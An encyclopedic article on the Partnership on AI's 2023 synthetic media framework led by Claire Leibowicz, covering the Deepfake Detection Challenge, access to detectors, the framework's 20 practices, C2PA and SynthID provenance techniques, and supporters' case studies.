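# Claire Leibowicz and the Partnership on AI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media

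## The Partnership on AI program and its path from deepfake detection to the framework

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, news organizations, universities and civil society groups. On February 27, 2023, it published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for organizations that build, create or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video. Claire Leibowicz, the head of PAI's AI and Media Integrity program, led the framework's development. Eighteen organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and the BBC, formally signed on as supporters.

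Synthetic media are images, audio, video or mixed content generated or modified, usually with AI, and often realistic enough to pass for a recording. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. One way to check whether a clip is genuine is detection, which searches the file for traces of manipulation, mostly with a machine learning model. This needs no cooperation from whoever made the clip, but it gives only a probability. Another way is to check content provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. Such a record can be much more reliable, but it exists only if a camera or editing program created one. PAI's program started with detection, and the difficulties it had there help explain why it later wrote guidance for the makers and publishers of synthetic media.

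### Members, money and the media program

Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the partnership in New York on September 28, 2016, according to Google DeepMind (2016). Apple, which had taken part in the preparations, soon became the sixth founding member, International Business Times reported. The six companies funded the partnership's early years with multi-year grants. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude.

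Every company that joins makes an annual charitable contribution. PAI treats this as general support that the donor cannot earmark, so that no company can pay for a particular program or finding. Foundations supply most of the rest. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, granted $750,000 over three years from 2022. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies provided 53% of revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. The ban on earmarking prevents the most direct kind of influence, but PAI still relies on company money, and several of the companies that contribute make or host the media that the framework covers.

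PAI's media work began in 2018 with an expert group chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people use video as evidence. In September 2019 PAI added a standing body, the AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee. Its nine members were Amazon, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, Facebook, the anti-misinformation nonprofit First Draft, Microsoft, The New York Times, WITNESS and XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize contests. Leibowicz, who has worked at PAI since its inception, oversees the committee, according to her ISOJ conference biography, *Claire Leibowicz*. PAI has since built on the media work to create a broader program on AI and human connection.

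### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The committee's first task was to oversee the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook, PAI, Microsoft and academics from eight universities announced on September 5, 2019. The contest offered $1 million in prizes for software that could tell face-swapped videos from genuine ones. Forensic experts could examine an important video by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands of videos that people upload every day. Automatic detectors needed many examples to learn from, and the existing collections were small and often included people who had never agreed to appear.

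*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook built a larger dataset. The company paid 3,426 actors to speak on camera in ordinary rooms and streets, and they agreed to let software alter their faces. Most of the fakes were made with an autoencoder, the type of program behind most public deepfakes at the time. One encoder learns to compress pictures of two people into features they have in common, such as pose and lighting. Two decoders each learn to rebuild one person's face from those features. Running footage of the first person through the encoder and then through the second person's decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's pose and lighting.

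Entrants trained their models on one set of clips and saw their scores on a second. They then submitted their code, and the organizers decided the prizes by running it on a third set that no entrant had seen.

| Clips | Number | Share of deepfakes | What the models had not met before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | (used for learning) |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 new actors, one new face-swap method, distortions such as blur and overlaid text |
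| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | Half came from the internet; half showed 260 further actors, with some new distortions |

For each clip, a model had to output the probability that it was fake. The organizers ranked entries by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over all clips. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer raises the score far more when the model gave it a high probability. A program that outputs 0.5 for every clip scores about 0.69. Roughly 40% of the submissions did worse than that on the hidden clips.

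The contest closed on March 31, 2020 with 2,114 entrants and 35,109 models. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported that the best model on the public test classified 82.56% of clips correctly. On the hidden test, Selim Seferbekov's winning model classified 65.18% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. His model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The public leader fell to about 57% and 905th place on the hidden test.

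The 65% figure combines very different results on the two halves of the hidden test. The winner's log loss was 0.198 on the staged clips but 0.661 on the clips from the internet, hardly better than answering 0.5 for every clip. Some of what the models had learned did carry over to the internet clips. Given one fake and one genuine clip from the internet, the best of them would rate the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time. But their wrong answers were given with far too much confidence, which log loss penalizes heavily.

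A platform that scanned every video would also get many false alarms, because deepfakes are so rare. Dolhansky and colleagues estimated that they might make up less than one in a million of the videos people post. If a detector caught every deepfake and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine videos, then among a million genuine videos and one fake it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. To account for this, the researchers computed a weighted precision, TP / (TP + α × FP), where TP is the number of fakes correctly flagged, FP is the number of genuine videos wrongly flagged, and α corrects for how much rarer fakes are in real life than in the test. Even with α set at only 100, the precision of the leading entries fell sharply.

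### What the committee advised

PAI had said that the committee would oversee the contest independently, but Facebook, which funded the contest and made the data, held one of the committee's nine seats, so its independence was limited. PAI's *On AI & Media Integrity* lists the topics the committee discussed, which included the scoring rules, the leaderboard, the conditions of access to the finished models and the entry requirements. It says that members also pressed for tools that journalists and fact-checkers could use.

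The committee's lessons appeared in a March 2020 report, *The Deepfake Detection Challenge: Insights and Recommendations for AI and Media Integrity*. Its central demand, according to Leibowicz (2020) in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, was that people outside the largest technology companies get better access to detectors, without giving access to people who make malicious fakes. Much of the advice concerned contest design. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the report recommended varied, realistic data and scoring rules that account for how rare fakes are. It also recommended holding contests often, because the field can change within a few months, and putting some of the prize money toward interfaces that non-specialists can understand.

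The report also warned against expecting too much of detection. A 2019 video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk was real footage that had been slowed down. Researchers call such low-tech manipulations cheapfakes, and a detector trained to spot face swaps would not be expected to flag them. An unaltered video with a false caption contains no manipulation to detect. The report therefore suggested using automatic tools for triage, to choose which clips a person should look at.

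The committee wanted a compromise on releasing the winning models. Researchers would publish papers about their methods at once, trusted organizations would receive the software immediately under a restricted license, and everyone else would wait six months to a year for the code. Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz (2020) explained in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* that the delay would give defenders a head start. The committee appears to have had only an advisory role in the release, which seems not to have followed its plan. In June 2020, less than three months after the contest closed, Facebook said that it was helping the winners release their code, and the dataset paper directed readers to GitHub repositories for at least four of the five winning entries. Facebook did have three universities attack the winning models to find their weaknesses, in line with another of the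 report's recommendations.

### The detection dilemma

A year later, *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) examined the question of access to detection tools, drawing on three workshops with ten specialists in news, technology, machine learning and human rights. Journalists and human rights investigators need to judge suspicious footage, sometimes to expose a fake and sometimes to defend genuine evidence of abuse against claims that it is fake. But anyone who can use a detector can also test forgeries on it and learn what it misses. As the paper puts it, "the more accessible detection technology becomes, the more easily it can be circumvented."

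How far this holds depends on what a developer exposes. Publishing a complete, trained model gives forgers everything they need to evade the detector, and unlimited online queries give a determined forger enough. Publishing the design without the trained weights, the numbers a model learns during training, is safer because only groups with their own data and computing power can rebuild it. A developer can also admit only vetted users, limit their queries and suspend accounts that show unusual activity. Keeping the detector's existence secret offers the most protection, but it helps no one outside the organization.

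If developers share too little, there is also less research on detection, and most defenders never receive the improvements. Organizations in poorer countries are the most likely to go without. The three authors therefore recommended "goldilocks exposure". A small trusted group would hold the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, for media that could affect millions of people, because adversaries can learn from each visible use. Civil society organizations would vet local journalists and investigators for access to weaker versions, and escalate the most dangerous cases.

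The paper offers no settled method for drawing up the list of trusted users. Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz had proposed in 2020 that a neutral body "such as PAI" could act as a clearinghouse. Tech Policy Press' *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* also treats who decides, and on what basis, as the central obstacle. Whoever keeps the list would have considerable power over whose evidence is considered, and a body that depends on companies for much of its income would have to show that it could use that power fairly.

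Keeping a detector secret also has a limit, because it protects whatever ability the detector has but cannot help it cope with unfamiliar material. The models failed on a large share of the clips in the hidden test, which no entrant had seen, even though the clips were not meant to defeat particular detectors. (Leibowicz and her co-authors describe those clips as data from Facebook's users; the dataset paper says half came from the internet and half from newly staged footage.)

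### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 scores are out of date because they measured early detectors against face swaps, and generators now produce whole scenes and voices from a written request. Detection has also advanced. A 2026 contest, *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, drew 337 participants, and its best entries combined several detectors, built them on large general-purpose models and trained them on deliberately degraded material. The organizers again kept a private test set to catch entries that had only adapted to the test set available to participants.

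Newer detectors still perform worse on unfamiliar material than on familiar material. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Compared with earlier benchmarks, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A drop that large leaves a nearly perfect detector doing little better than guessing. Accuracy above 90% on one set of data may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector will perform on the next clip a newsroom receives.

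WITNESS (2025) judged that existing tools were not truly reliable against real-world harms, and proposed a benchmark that also assesses whether a tool is transparent, accessible and suited to where people use it. A recent case shows why accuracy alone would not be enough. Fact-checkers received a leaked call in which a Georgian clergyman, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, appeared to withdraw his support for protests. They had to establish both whether AI had made the recording and whether the voice was his, since a human impersonator leaves no trace of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes how experts in such cases compare the recording with authentic samples of the speaker.

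### From detection to the framework

The 2021 paper had already suggested another approach, under the heading "Play offense." Most people who make synthetic media use consumer tools. If those tools put a signature or watermark into everything they produce, platforms can check for a known mark, which is far easier than inferring manipulation from stray artifacts. App stores could require such marks. The paper acknowledged that this would not stop a government with its own engineers, but said it should stop teenage bullies and small-time propagandists. It therefore argued that the companies behind the most accessible tools had the most influence. Provenance standards such as C2PA, an open standard for cryptographically signed records, take the same approach.

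PAI spent a year consulting on questions that even a good detector can't settle, such as which uses a toolmaker should forbid and when a broadcaster should label a clip. More than 100 people contributed and over 50 organizations helped refine the framework, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. The framework was timely because image generators and chatbots had reached a mass public in the months before its publication. Leibowicz said at the launch that AI-generated art, text and music had taken "the world by storm".

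Ten organizations backed the framework on the first day. Adobe and OpenAI make widely used creative and generative tools. Three startups sell more specialized tools, Synthesia and D-ID for animating digital presenters and Respeecher for cloning voices. TikTok and the dating company Bumble run platforms on which synthetic media can spread. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada are broadcasters, and WITNESS is a human rights organization. Some endorsements were cautious. The BBC's director of research and development said the broadcaster would reflect the work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate".

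Meta, Microsoft and Google joined later. Five more organizations followed, bringing the total to 18: Code for Africa, a network of civic technologists and journalists; Meedan, a nonprofit that builds software for fact-checkers; the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI); Thorn, which works against the sexual exploitation of children; and Truepic, a company that authenticates photographs and video. Partnership on AI's *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* presents these five as a way to bring in more civil society, academic and startup views.

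Supporting the framework is separate from belonging to PAI. Seven of the 18 supporters, including TikTok, Bumble and all three launch startups, are not listed as partners in PAI's 2025 annual report. Of the six companies that founded PAI and paid for its first years, Google, Meta and Microsoft became supporters, but Amazon, Apple and IBM did not.

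## What the framework asks of toolmakers, creators and distributors

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) sets out 20 numbered practices in four pages. They cover builders, who make the tools; creators, who use them; and distributors, who publish or host the results. One organization can have several roles. For example, a social media platform with its own image generator is both a builder and a distributor. Three duties recur: the people shown should give informed consent, audiences should be able to learn that the media is synthetic, and organizations should act against harmful uses while leaving room for responsible ones.

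### Harmful and responsible uses

Practices 1 to 3 apply to every role. Organizations should work together on research, technical tools, media literacy and policy proposals (practice 1), and study which uses are responsible or harmful (practice 2). When someone uses synthetic media to cause harm, organizations should pursue reasonable ways to limit that harm (practice 3).

The framework lists six techniques that can be used responsibly or to cause harm, such as inventing a realistic persona, removing an object from a genuine photograph, or showing a real person saying something they never said. A fake speech, for example, can be satire or an attempt to deceive voters, depending on the setting.

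Appendix B lists 14 harms to guard against. Some concern money and secrets: fraud, extortion, market manipulation, espionage, and impersonating someone to gain information or privileges. Others concern abuse of individuals, such as bullying, defamation, non-consensual sexual content, and child exploitation. The list also covers deceiving voters, spreading disinformation, inciting hatred or violence, sending deceptive messages in bulk, and running fake accounts at scale to simulate public opinion. It doesn't rank the harms or explain how to tell satire from defamation. PAI acknowledges that many uses fall into gray areas, so each organization has to judge those cases itself.

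### Builders: practices 4 to 9

Builders include open-source developers, academic researchers, app stores and companies that sell generators. The framework asks them to explain to users what their tools can do and the risks they carry (practice 4), and to publish a policy on permitted uses and try to enforce it (practice 9). It also asks them to support research into what data about synthetic media is worth collecting and reporting (practice 7).

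The other builder practices concern disclosure. Direct disclosure is a notice the audience can see or hear, such as a label, a caption, a visible watermark or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is a machine-readable signal in the file, such as signed metadata or an invisible watermark. Builders should give creators and distributors the means to disclose (practice 5) and make "best efforts" to put indirect disclosure into their datasets, models and outputs (practice 6). They should also develop durable marks and offer them as open source (practice 8). Under the same practice, they should keep manipulation as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", although these two aims are in tension.

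### Creators: practices 10 and 11

Creators range from studios to hobbyists and include anyone who commissions synthetic media. The framework asks them to be open about how they obtained informed consent from the people shown, what rules they follow and what risks synthetic content carries (practice 10). It also asks them to disclose synthetic elements, especially where knowing about them would change how people perceive the content (practice 11).

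Practice 10 excuses creators from explaining consent when they have "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". Practice 11 has no such exception, so a satirist who fakes a prime minister singing may do so without the prime minister's permission but should still disclose the fake. The exception also covers only creators. Under practice 17, publishers should ensure that the people shown have consented to distribution, even when the work is satire. A comedy show could therefore follow practice 10 and still leave its broadcaster in breach of practice 17. PAI probably did not intend this, since it lists satire among the responsible uses.

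### Distributors: practices 12 to 20

PAI distinguishes publishers, such as broadcasters, which mostly carry their own content, from platforms, which mostly host other people's. It asks both to disclose third-party synthetic media when they "confidently detect" it (practice 12) and to publish a policy on synthetic media (practice 13).

Publishers have the more demanding duties:

- Practice 14: act promptly after unknowingly distributing harmful synthetic media.
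- Practice 15: attribute synthetic media, and label it clearly enough that no reasonable viewer would take it for real.
- Practice 16: work toward recording the provenance of all their media, genuine as well as synthetic.
- Practice 17: ensure that there is consent for distribution, even if the subject has already agreed to the making of the content.

Platforms should look for harmful synthetic media using reasonable technical methods, user reports and staff (practice 18). They should respond promptly by labeling it, removing it or downranking it, which means showing it to fewer people (practice 19), and they should teach users what they may post (practice 20). The duty to respond begins only once a platform knows about the harmful media, so a platform can reduce its duties by searching less. Practice 18 counters that incentive, but it covers only "reasonable" measures.

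Platforms had used labels, downranking and removal against misinformation for years, and Leibowicz had already studied how people felt about them. For *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (Saltz, Barari and colleagues, 2021), she and three co-authors surveyed 1,207 Americans from March 19 to 22, 2021. They recruited respondents from an opt-in online panel, with quotas to match the population on gender, age and income. They asked about interventions such as "false information" labels, not about labels for AI-generated media.

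Forty-nine percent of respondents had seen such a label since the 2020 presidential election. Just over 40% believed that platforms checked most or all content, and 17.5% were unsure. Support differed between Republicans and Democrats by roughly one standard deviation. When asked about labels they had found inappropriate, 59% of strong Republicans and 43% of strong Democrats blamed biased judgment rather than an honest mistake by a person or program. Support was higher among people who trusted public institutions and people who had seen labels they thought appropriate. Whether a platform labeled, downranked or removed a post made little difference, which suggested to the researchers that people disagreed about whether platforms should intervene at all.

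These are correlations, and people who already favored labels may have judged them more kindly. Only 52% of respondents passed the second of two attention checks, although excluding those who failed did not change the results. The survey was also taken a few months after a bitter election, and it measured attitudes rather than whether labels work. Still, it gives some support to the caution in practice 12, because people who had seen labels they considered wrong supported labeling less. The drawback of that caution is that a fake no one can confidently identify goes unlabeled.

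### How a signed record works

The framework's main example of indirect disclosure is C2PA, short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Users see its records under the name Content Credentials. Microsoft had described a similar system before the framework existed: England, Malvar and colleagues (2020), in *AMP*, proposed that publishers sign a "manifest" for each piece of media, and C2PA uses the same word for its records. As C2PA specifies it, a camera or editing program creates a manifest in four steps:

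1. It writes a set of statements, or assertions, about the file. These must include the actions it performed, such as "created" or "edited".
2. It runs the file's contents through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code that changes if the data changes at all. Another mandatory assertion, the hard binding, stores this code.
3. It hashes each assertion and lists the results in a single document, the claim.
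4. It signs the claim with a private key, and usually embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file.

Suppose F is the file's content and A₁ to Aₙ are the assertions, one of which contains the hash H(F). The claim includes H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ), and the signature covers the claim. A checking program verifies the signature with the signer's public key and confirms that the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on a trusted list. It then recalculates every hash. Altering the content changes H(F), altering an assertion changes that assertion's hash, and altering the claim invalidates the signature. When a C2PA program edits the file later, it adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". The prompt for an AI generator can also be an ingredient.

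A valid manifest proves who signed the file and that no one has altered it since. C2PA (2025) states that the standard does not assess whether the recorded information is true. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the signer has been a piece of hardware or software rather than a person. Anything a user types in, such as a note that the subject consented, belongs in a part of the claim that the signer does not attest to. C2PA can therefore help a lot with the framework's duty of disclosure but only a little with its duty of consent.

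*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a 2026 critique, calls C2PA promising but concludes that no one should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This matters for practice 16, which suggests C2PA to news publishers in particular. C2PA had already defended its basic design, which uses the same kind of certificate that web browsers use to verify secure sites. It also runs a program in which companies must show that their products follow the standard, because a poorly built product can undermine a sound specification.

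### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. The most widely documented example is Google's SynthID, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe in detail. It relies on two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image and changes its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The decoder takes any image and produces a score for whether the mark is there. Training adjusts the two together to

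minimize E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, f is the encoder and g is the decoder. τ is a random distortion such as cropping or compression, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, and E is the average over images and distortions. The decoder should output +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, even after distortion. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit ε. Raising ε helps the mark survive distortion but makes it easier to see.

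By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, hides 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is enough for an identifying code but not an editing history. The researchers tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations, at a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images. It detected 99.98% of marked images on average, and 99.72% with each alteration at its most severe. The best rival system detected 90.62% and 83.37%.

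Google ran those tests itself, and they cover everyday changes rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker might use another AI model to redraw the image without its mark, or forge a mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make attacks harder. They warn that marks become particularly easy to remove once the models are public. Practice 8 calls for marks that are both durable and open source, but this evidence suggests builders may have to choose between the two. Leibowicz and her co-authors described much the same dilemma for detectors in 2021.

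### What survives when a file travels

Platforms often compress and resize uploads. The result may look identical, but its bytes are different, so the hash in a C2PA manifest no longer matches, and the record fails unless the platform signs a new one that describes the change. England and colleagues identified this problem in 2020. Many platforms drop the record instead. A screenshot also loses it, because the new file contains only the visible picture, and anyone can delete metadata on purpose.

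A watermark remains when metadata is deleted and usually survives compression, resizing and screenshots, though heavy editing can damage it. If a file loses its manifest but the signer has stored a copy of the manifest online, a program can find that copy through the watermark or through a fingerprint, a set of features calculated from the content that also matches near copies. Fingerprints can match the wrong file, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

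OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adopts both methods. The company has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024 and began adding SynthID watermarks in May 2026. Supported audio has carried SynthID since July. The two signals can disagree. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a trusted C2PA record but no detected watermark. Finding neither signal is not evidence that a picture is genuine, and OpenAI draws no conclusion from it, because the file may have lost its marks or come from another company's model, whose output the checker cannot recognize.

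### One fake video, from generator to broadcaster

Suppose a campaign worker uses an AI generator to make a realistic video of a senator announcing the closure of a local hospital. The senator never said this. The worker posts the video on a platform, and a broadcaster finds it there.

| Party | Practices that apply | What happens if this party has not joined and ignores the practices |
|---|---|---|
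| Generator | Add a signed record and a watermark (6); offer a visible label (5); enforce its use policy (9) | The video starts out unmarked. Everyone else depends on the worker's honesty, detectors and user reports. |
| Campaign worker | Explain how the senator consented (10); disclose the fake (11) | The worker posts a screen recording, which has no signed record. A watermark may survive. |
| Platform | Look for harmful fakes (18); label those it confidently detects (12); label, downrank or remove the video (19) | Viewers see no label, and processing breaks the signed record. The broadcaster gets a file with a watermark at most. |
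| Broadcaster | Label the video clearly (15); check for consent (17); correct any mistake promptly (14) | The video airs as news, even if the file still has an intact record. |

The most serious gap is at the generator, because a deceptive campaign can choose a tool that adds no marks. The platform and the broadcaster could then follow every practice and still let the video through, because Practice 12 covers only what a distributor confidently detects, and detectors often fail on unfamiliar material. Even a marked video needs a checker that can read its marks. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio and PDFs, but not video, and it detects only OpenAI's own signals.

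The framework's practices for distributors also don't include preserving the provenance records that arrive with uploads, even though platforms are where those records are most likely to get lost. Practice 16, on provenance systems, applies only to publishers. Practice 8 calls for durable disclosure but is addressed to builders, so it would apply to a platform only if the platform saw itself as a builder.

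Read literally, practice 17 would also stop the broadcaster's news program from showing the video even to debunk it, since the senator never consented. But in practice 15, PAI clearly expects journalists to report on harmful fakes, with labels and context. PAI did not say so, but the sensible reading is that practice 17 covers only synthetic media a broadcaster uses in its own programming.

### Loose wording and open boundaries

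The framework's wording is looser for builders, who should "take steps" and make "best efforts", than for publishers, who should "ensure" consent and "avoid" unlabeled fakes. This was reasonable in 2023 because, as PAI noted under practice 6, durable disclosure was still an open research problem. Flexible wording also lets the same text apply to a hobbyist and to Google, and lets expectations rise as the technology improves. A large company whose only disclosure mark disappears on upload would have a harder time calling that its best effort today than in 2023. But without audits, the company itself usually decides whether its efforts are good enough.

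Appendix A limits the framework to images, audio and video, though it suggests that writers of synthetic text may find it useful. This limit fits awkwardly with Appendix B, which lists deceptive bulk messages, often text, among the harms. The C2PA technical standard has since added plain text documents in version 2.3, and in October 2026 OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act.

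PAI also concentrated on highly realistic media. It acknowledged that what looks realistic depends on the audience, and that crude fakes can also do harm, as with fake intimate images. The framework does not cover genuine pictures with false captions. Yet in *It matters how platforms label manipulated media*, a set of design principles that Leibowicz helped write, Saltz, Shane and colleagues had called old images in a new context a far more common problem than deepfakes.

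The hardest question is how much editing calls for a label. The framework defines synthetic media as content that someone has "generated or modified", commonly with AI, which taken literally could include a cropped photograph. Practice 11 emphasizes edits that change how people perceive the content, but the word "especially" means that it doesn't exclude other edits. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that runs from cropping and color correction, through retouching and removing objects, to face swaps and cloned voices. Most people would want a warning on a face swap, but few would want one on a brightened photograph. The difficult cases lie between, such as a news picture that gives a false impression of a real event because someone has thinned out the crowd. C2PA avoids the problem by listing the edits without deciding whether the result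 counts as synthetic. Someone still has to decide whether the listed edits call for a label, and PAI left that decision to the framework's supporters.

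## What the 18 supporting organizations reported in their case studies

Every supporter agreed to publish a case study about how it had handled a real decision. PAI does not audit or certify anyone, so these case studies were its main way of holding supporters to their commitments. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) explained that PAI could not make organizations follow the practices but could insist that they report on them, and that outsiders could use the reports to press for better conduct. Christian Cardona worked with Leibowicz on the cases at PAI.

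At the launch, Partnership on AI asked supporters for a new case every year. The finished collection contains one from each of the 18.

### How the reporting worked

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study*, the template for the first round, has eight sections, most of which mix required and suggested questions. Supporters had to explain how the problem arose, what harm was possible, how they handled consent and disclosure, whether they could measure how well the disclosure worked, and what made the framework difficult to apply. The question of whether the case was a gray area was suggested, not required. Supporters chose their own example and decided which of the framework's principles applied.

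Given that freedom, some organizations described a single hard decision, while others described their policies in general terms. Leibowicz and Cardona write that PAI "pushed emphatically for more detail". In the second, narrower questionnaire, PAI asked for a real example of content that someone should have labeled, or for which it was hard to tell whether a label was needed.

| Round | Supporters | Main subject |
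|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Adobe, BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok, WITNESS (PAI added a case of its own) | Consent, transparency, and harmful versus responsible uses |
| November 2024 | Meta, Microsoft, Stanford HAI, Thorn, Truepic | Direct disclosure |
| First half of 2025 | Google, Code for Africa, Meedan | Direct disclosure, elections, and misleading content about women |

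Thirteen of the 18 cases concern the supporter's own products or programs. The other five, from WITNESS, Stanford HAI, Thorn, Code for Africa and Meedan, examine media or tools that other people made.

### Hiding a face and recreating one

In 2022 the BBC commissioned a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally do not reveal their identity outside meetings. The BBC's guidelines recommend thoroughly blurring anonymous interviewees. The producers worried that blurring would make the speakers look like criminals and hide their emotions, so they used AI to give the speakers different faces. The trade magazine Broadcast reported that the film featured interviews with three members.

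According to Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), all the interviewees agreed to the face swap before filming began. A narrator explained the deepfake technology at the start, and the caption "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. Disclosure added no cost. But the caption did not mention AI, so viewers who missed the opening might not have realized they were looking at an invented face.

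CBC News faced nearly the same choice and decided the other way. A teacher in his early fifties had lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online romance scam and had not told his family. He would speak only if CBC concealed his identity. CBC changed some details of the case to protect privacy. Producers found software that would turn him into a virtual man of about the same age, with a different voice but the same tone and emotion.

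CBC's standards office refused, giving three reasons in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024). CBC did not know what the software company would do with the original footage. It could not rule out that the new face would resemble a real person or contain enough of the teacher's features to identify him. It also believed that viewers judge a person's character from a face, even when the face is labeled as fake.

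The two broadcasters differed most on that last point, and neither had evidence to settle it. The BBC had not studied how viewers reacted to the altered faces or whether they understood the captions. CBC had no data on whether an avatar would mislead people. The framework is compatible with both decisions because it calls for consent and disclosure but does not specify when a synthetic face is appropriate.

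CBC has since ruled out AI-generated voices and likenesses for confidential sources, but the BBC has continued to pursue AI disguises. *Safer, smarter storytelling with AI* (2025) describes an in-house BBC system that replaces a contributor's face with a consenting actor's. This meets some of CBC's objections, because the actor agreed to the use of their face and an in-house system can keep the footage away from outside companies. The on-screen caption now describes the face as "AI-disguised".

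D-ID's *Using AI to Touch Hearts and Raise Awareness* describes a campaign against domestic violence for which the company animated photographs of victims who had been killed, with Israeli actresses supplying the voices. D-ID asked the victims' immediate families for permission and let them help write the scripts. WITNESS examined an art project whose creator, according to Partnership on AI's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide*, made synthetic images of children without clear disclosure, and without permission from the archive that held the photographs or from the families. WITNESS recommended contacting relatives in such cases, but acknowledged that no one can be sure what a dead or missing person would have wanted.

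The BBC's and D-ID's projects both came before the published framework, so neither case can show that it changed a decision. NoCamels (2021) covered D-ID's campaign in November 2021, 15 months before Partnership on AI (PAI) published the framework, although D-ID said in *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework* that the framework "guided us" in consulting the families. The BBC film aired on December 7, 2022, almost 12 weeks before publication. The BBC may have drawn on drafts from PAI's yearlong consultation.

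### Stopping a video before it exists

Synthesia, which turns scripts into videos of digital presenters, checks each script before it makes the video. It also refuses to clone anyone without their consent, a rule that Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* dates to the company's founding in 2017. A toolmaker can stop a harmful video from being made, whereas a platform usually sees it only after someone uploads it.

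Synthesia sorts content into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and a gray zone. Its examples of the gray zone involved sexual health and cryptocurrency, where a video can be useful or misleading. Leibowicz and Cardona concluded that toolmakers and creators should share the work of moderation with platforms. They also warned that a few companies could end up deciding what people can say, and asked toolmakers to publish how they make such decisions. OpenAI, for example, had blocked requests for pictures of politicians, which prevents satire as well as deception.

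Partnership on AI's own case study, *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information*, describes calls that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A detection company traced the voice to software from ElevenLabs, which banned the account involved, but too late to stop the calls.

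Checks by toolmakers also do little about open models, which people can run on their own computers. PAI thought that whoever faked a recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka in 2023 had probably used an open model. But screening scripts has proved practical for a company that runs its own service. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) reports that Synthesia still assesses every script and has brought in an outside moderation firm to help.

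### Choosing a signal and wording a label

In Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), OpenAI compared three ways to identify images made by its DALL·E generator: metadata, invisible watermarks, and a classifier, which is a model trained to recognize DALL·E's output. Metadata requires few resources and is open to the public, but it is easily lost. OpenAI considered the watermarks available at the time too easy for a determined adversary to evade. It chose to start with the classifier.

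In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. OpenAI did not separate missed images from false alarms, so these figures give little indication of how many genuine photographs the classifier would wrongly flag. OpenAI would also decide who could use the classifier, so it disclosed nothing to an ordinary viewer, despite the title of the case. The C2PA records that OpenAI later adopted came closer to disclosure to viewers.

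An earlier failure had made OpenAI cautious. In January 2023 it released a classifier for AI-written text, warning that the tool was unreliable on short passages and in languages other than English. It withdrew the classifier that July because accuracy was low and it feared that people were relying on the results for important decisions despite the warnings. Leibowicz and Cardona praised this account and wanted every supporter to be as frank.

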